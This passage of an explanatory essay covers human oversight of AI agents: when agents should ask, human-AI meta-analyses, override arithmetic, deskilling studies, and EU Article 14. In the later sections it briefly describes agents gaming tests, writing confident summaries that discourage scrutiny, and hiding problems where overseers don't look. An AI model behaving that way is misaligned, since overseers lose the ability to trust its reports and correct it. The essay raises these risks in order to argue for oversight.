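Suppose an answer and a period of delay each carry a penalty of 1, a search carries a penalty of 0.1, and the person is available half the time. An agent waiting for an answer should then stop searching after five failures. When it should ask depends on the penalty for interrupting the person. If that penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. If it is 3, the agent should search once before asking, and if it is 60, it should ask only after six failures. That is more searching than it would do while waiting, because once it asks, it can no longer avoid the interruption.

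One might expect an agent with plenty of other work to ask later, since it has something useful to do in the meantime. Wang and colleagues prove that it should sometimes ask sooner. In their example, the records have an even chance of containing the answer, one search settles whether they do, and interrupting the person costs 1. The expected total costs work out as follows:

| Other work the agent still has | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask first, search if the person is unavailable |
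|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period's worth | 3.60 | 3.55 |

Searching for an answer takes no working time from an agent with nothing else to do, but a busy agent has to put off its other work to search. If it asks the person instead, it can do that work while it waits. Asking first is therefore slightly better for the busy agent, even though the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. So an agent that asks few questions isn't necessarily using its supervisor's time well.

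The best order for answering questions also depends on everything in the queue. In one of the paper's examples, task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, they should answer B first and let A's agent search the records, because the search will probably succeed and leave the person free for the third task. No fixed priority score for each question can produce both orders.

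Wang and colleagues therefore designed a policy that estimates how much any two tasks would delay each other. They tested it with AI agents that chose suppliers in groups of four tasks, while a simulated person gave scripted answers. When the person was available only a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the policy cut costs by an average of 11% compared with one that ignored the queue. The test covered only ten groups of tasks and the saving varied widely between them, but the average was close to the 9% that the model predicted. In the other three settings, the saving was 2.5% or less. In simulations, the average saving rose from 2% with four tasks to 12% with 48, which suggests that coordination matters more with more agents.

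The model assumes that every answer is correct and that answering takes the same effort however many agents are running. It therefore leaves out the time needed to switch between tasks, which Olsen and Goodrich expected to limit fan-out most, and the fatigue that makes people approve requests without reading them. Both omissions probably make its recommended number of questions too high when one person supervises many agents.

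### Developers with several coding agents

Some developers already work this way. Wang and colleagues cite usage evidence from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that people run several agents at once, follow each in a separate thread, and step in to clarify, review or correct. They also cite an internal study at Anthropic in which employees built tools to prioritize competing requests from agents.

These accounts describe how people organize the work, but not how many errors those people miss. In the first Magentic-UI study, participants supervised three tasks at once and mostly ended up with wrong answers. But nobody supervised a single task with the same display, so the errors may have had little to do with the number of agents. A better test would give the same developers one, three and six agents with planted errors, and measure how the detection rate changes.

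## Does the power to take over improve results?

Designers and lawmakers often let a person overrule a machine because they expect the two together to do better than either alone. Testing this requires an experiment that measures how well the person and the machine each perform alone and how well they perform together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

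### What 106 experiments found

In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues measured results with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
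| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the stronger of the two did better alone than both did together. The combination beat both parties only where the person was the stronger one. The losses came mainly from tasks with a fixed set of answers (−0.27). On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the average difference was +0.19, which could be due to chance.

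Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, and with the AI they reached 69%, which is worse than the AI alone. On identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

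The systems in these experiments are old, and most were not generative AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. The comparison is also demanding, because an organization doesn't know which party is better until it has tested both.

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53, from 1,955 comparisons) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35, from the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone). Leaving out eight unusual experiments changed the second figure to −0.20.

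The agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. The update includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so most of the models tested were probably weaker than those of late 2026. Still, the pattern has appeared in two almost entirely separate sets of experiments. Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, although this was one of many exploratory comparisons.

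### When overriding does more harm than good

An override can correct a machine's error, but it can also replace a good decision with a bad one. Suppose a machine is right in a share r of cases. If the person corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share s of its right decisions, the final decision is right in

r + (1 − r)c − rs

of cases. The power to override improves accuracy only if (1 − r)c is greater than rs. Here is what happens over 1,000 decisions when a person corrects 40% of the errors and spoils 5% of the right decisions:

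| Machine's accuracy alone | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Accuracy with overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 | 35 | 78.5% |
| 90% | 40 | 45 | 89.5% |
| 98% | 8 | 49 | 93.9% |

The person is equally skilled in every row, but a better machine leaves fewer errors to correct and more right decisions to spoil. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the person improves results only if the share of errors they correct is more than nine times the share of right decisions they spoil. In practice, people may override a better machine less often, which would limit the damage.

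In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a model judged whether statements were deceptive with about 90% accuracy, but people who saw its judgments reached only 76%. In every 100 cases, they must have rejected at least 14 correct judgments, or 24 if they also corrected all ten of the model's errors. Telling people how accurate and confident the model was did not prevent this.

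The calculation counts every mistake equally, which is often inappropriate. In the last row of the table, overriding is still worthwhile if a corrected error would have done more than about six times the harm of a spoiled decision. For example, a developer loses a few minutes by blocking a safe command but may save a database by stopping a wrong deletion. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail decisions, where including a person may be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very harmful errors.

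### Better ways to combine two judgments

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides, with one in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without knowing what the AI said. Judging separately was more accurate across ten datasets. People who saw the AI's advice rarely changed their minds when it was right and they were wrong, but the second person often reached the right answer without seeing the advice.

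The usual arrangement was better at rejecting wrong advice, but wrong advice was uncommon in these datasets. Separate judgments might therefore be worse where the AI's few errors are dangerous. Separate judgments also take extra work, since one person must judge every case and another must settle disagreements.

People may also override badly because they never learn how their decisions turned out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the original 106 experiments. Only ten papers included conditions in which people saw the correct answer after each case. The average difference between the human–AI combination and the better party alone was +0.12 with such feedback and −0.17 without it. When the AI explained its answers, the averages were +0.30 with feedback and −0.31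 without it.

The difference with explanations is large and plausible, because feedback lets people learn whether an explanation is a sign of a right answer. But it comes from comparing different studies, none of which varied only the feedback. Such feedback may also be hard to provide at work. A developer who approves a faulty change may not find out for months, and one who blocks a command may never learn whether it was safe.

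### The ironies of automation

A person who is better than the machine today may not stay better. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. The operator has to watch for faults and take over when something unusual happens, using skills they rarely get to practice because of the automation. Operators therefore need more training than they did before the job was automated, and those working with the most reliable systems may need the most because they get the least practice.

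Bainbridge also warned that although the first people to supervise an automated system had learned the job by doing it, later generations could not be expected to have done so. Automation might therefore cause experts to lose skills they no longer practice and keep beginners from ever learning them.

### Can airline pilots still fly by hand?

In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic maneuvers by instruments without automation. They performed below the standard for an airline pilot's license. The result doesn't show that automation caused their poor performance, since nobody had tested the same pilots earlier in their careers.

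Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, found that some skills fade more than others. They tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, could still scan the instruments and work the controls reasonably well, although few practiced without automation.

They had much more trouble with tasks that depended on keeping track of the flight. Without the flight computer and its map, only one of the 16 completed an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing with no significant error. Seven missed the point where they should have broken off the approach, and six then flew the wrong heading.

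The researchers also made instruments fail and disabled the warnings that would normally report the failures. When the airspeed readings became false, as on Air France 447, all but one pilot followed them until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots triggered the warning at least four times. Nearly all eventually worked out what was wrong, but often too late to avoid the consequences.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors. This fits the idea that pilots keep their skills by actively following what the automation does, but a general tendency to lose concentration could explain both the wandering thoughts and the errors. The experiment also lacked a group of pilots who had flown without automation. Real crews might do better, because the copilot in the experiment was told not to offer advice.

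A larger experiment, *Flying the Needles* (2016), gives clearer evidence about the effect of practice. In it, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and use automation intensively, followed the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school. Airlines had not assigned the pilots to long-haul or short-haul fleets at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. The finding doesn't contradict Casner's, because Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations and could have missed a smaller loss of precision.

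### Endoscopists before and after AI

Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera and remove growths called adenomas, which can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked whether doctors who regularly use AI do worse without it.

The study included 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers that began using AI in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

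A decline this fast is surprising in doctors with an average of 27 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI made the doctors less motivated and focused when it was off, which would be a change in behavior more than a loss of skill.

The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the free capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists, almost doubling the number of examinations in the second period. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than without AI in the first period. AI usually raises detection, so adenomas may have become rarer among the patients or harder to find. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but couldn't adjust for every difference between the patients.

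A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
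|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' results hardly changed, and the confidence interval excludes a relative decline as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors did better with AI. Some of the gain seemed to last, but that lasting part disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. Three of the seven had found polyps less often than the group average from the start, and they did very few examinations in the last period, which raised the average. The confidence interval still allows a modest lasting effect.

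The two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors also kept alternating between days with and without AI, which may have encouraged them to relax on the days without it. The Norwegian study is stronger because its comparison was planned in advance and it followed the same doctors for longer. Together, the studies don't establish that AI makes experienced endoscopists lose their skill.

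### Learning to code with AI

The evidence about beginners is also mixed, but more worrying. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it and didn't finish the task significantly faster. Developers who delegated the work to the AI had the lowest scores.

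The random assignment makes it likely that AI caused the lower average score. It doesn't show that delegating was the reason, because the developers chose how to use the AI. The experiment also measured only how much people learned about one library over a short time, so it can't show whether experienced developers lose skills they already have.

By contrast, a trial with students in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that access to AI raised scores on a test taken without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports the first gain as 0.27 standard deviations among 211 participants. Students who used the AI to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

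That paper also describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved people's immediate results but harmed their later work without it. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, but similar patterns in several studies suggest that how people use the help matters.

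This is close to what Bainbridge predicted for future supervisors. A developer who learns a library by having an agent write the code may not know enough to notice when the agent misuses the library.

### Article 14 and its critics

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

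These duties do not apply yet. The first were due in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to systems in listed areas such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people can't reliably do the oversight most of them require. Green argued that the policies also make matters worse, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing out that a person checks it. Green proposed that agencies first justify using the algorithm at all, then show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review.

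Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, which supports Green's doubts. The meta-analyses support them only in part, since people did improve results where they were better at the task than the machine. But that finding strengthens the case for Green's remedy, because only a test can show whether a particular overseer helps. Article 14 requires providers to make oversight possible but sets no minimum for how many errors the overseer must catch.

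Madeleine Clare Elish raised a different objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human supervisor can absorb the blame for a failure in the same way, protecting the technology and its maker, even if the supervisor had little control over what happened. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The operator was partly at fault, but Uber had removed safeguards that didn't depend on one person's attention.

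A rule can reduce this risk by specifying what supervisors must have. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says they need to know they may override the system, have training that includes cases where it is wrong, and get the relevant information when they decide. They also need real authority, meaning that overriding the system must not hurt their careers, for example by lowering their output figures.

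### Can oversight protect the overseer?

In their August 2026 position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that overseeing an agent wears down the attention, judgment and skill that oversight requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, developers train agents on those approvals, and agents learn to write confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

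Some of their remedies are for the companies that build agents, and others are for the companies that use them. Developers can ask reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the agent's recommendation, and can require explicit verification before consequential actions. They can also group related changes into one review and let software check whatever doesn't need human judgment. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, and have people regularly do the underlying work without AI. They can also stop rewarding reviewers for speed and make sure nobody reviews work whose approval benefits them.

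Mitchell and colleagues also suggest measuring oversight directly, by planting errors or by tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data against staff, and that people may change how they work to score well on the measure.

They respond to three objections. They answer the claim that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that authorizing a chain of actions is harder than judging a search result. They accept that better displays would help, but doubt that displays can overcome fatigue. They also reject the idea that well-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, partly because developers often train models on human approval, which is a poor guide when the people giving it are tired.

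The first reply is the weakest, because it relies on users' own reports and early measurements of brain activity. The Norwegian trial shows that regular use of AI doesn't always erode skill. The remedies are mostly sensible, and the results on independent judgments give some support to having people record their own view before they see the agent's. But nobody has tested the remedies together on people who supervise agents, and users may dislike the extra steps enough to turn them off.

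### The case for keeping human authority

Accountability can be a good reason for a person to keep authority over a more accurate machine. A patient or a defendant may be entitled to an explanation from someone who can answer for the decision and change it. Elish's objection limits this argument, because a person who couldn't have understood or influenced a decision can't meaningfully answer for it. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that people are also meant to bring fairness and reflection, which a model can't supply alone, but it finds that human involvement has a mixed record.

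People may also have information that the machine lacks. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, reports that judges often override algorithmic recommendations and that some do better than the algorithm. When researchers gave a model additional information, it predicted the better judges' decisions more accurately and the weaker judges' decisions less accurately. The better judges had probably made good use of facts that the algorithm didn't consider. If a court gives every judge the same power to override, some will use it badly, so it would help to measure whose overrides improve results.

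The strongest reason to keep human authority is that a machine may be accurate and still pursue the wrong aim. A coding agent that passes every test may have learned to satisfy the tests instead of the user, and its measured accuracy would not reveal this. Counting good and bad overrides is enough only if past accuracy is a good guide to future errors and no single error is catastrophic. Suppose that human authority spoils five more decisions in every thousand than it corrects, but that each thousand decisions also carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious machine failure that people could stop. Authority is then worth keeping if such a failure would do more harm than 50,000 spoiled decisions.

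AI developers give similar reasons. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic tells its models to put safety first when aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Its reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) also requires its models to remain subject to human oversight as they serve people. According to THE Journal, a draft code that Microsoft published in September 2026 requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, though Microsoft had not yet used the code in training.

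In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The US weapons directive and Article 14 already set narrower requirements.

A company can let an agent do routine work unattended and still keep the power to stop it, narrow its permissions or replace it. Anthropic takes roughly this position when it argues against requiring a person to approve each action. But someone still has to notice a problem in time to stop the agent. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect could hide a problem there, so limits on its access have to hold even when nobody is suspicious.
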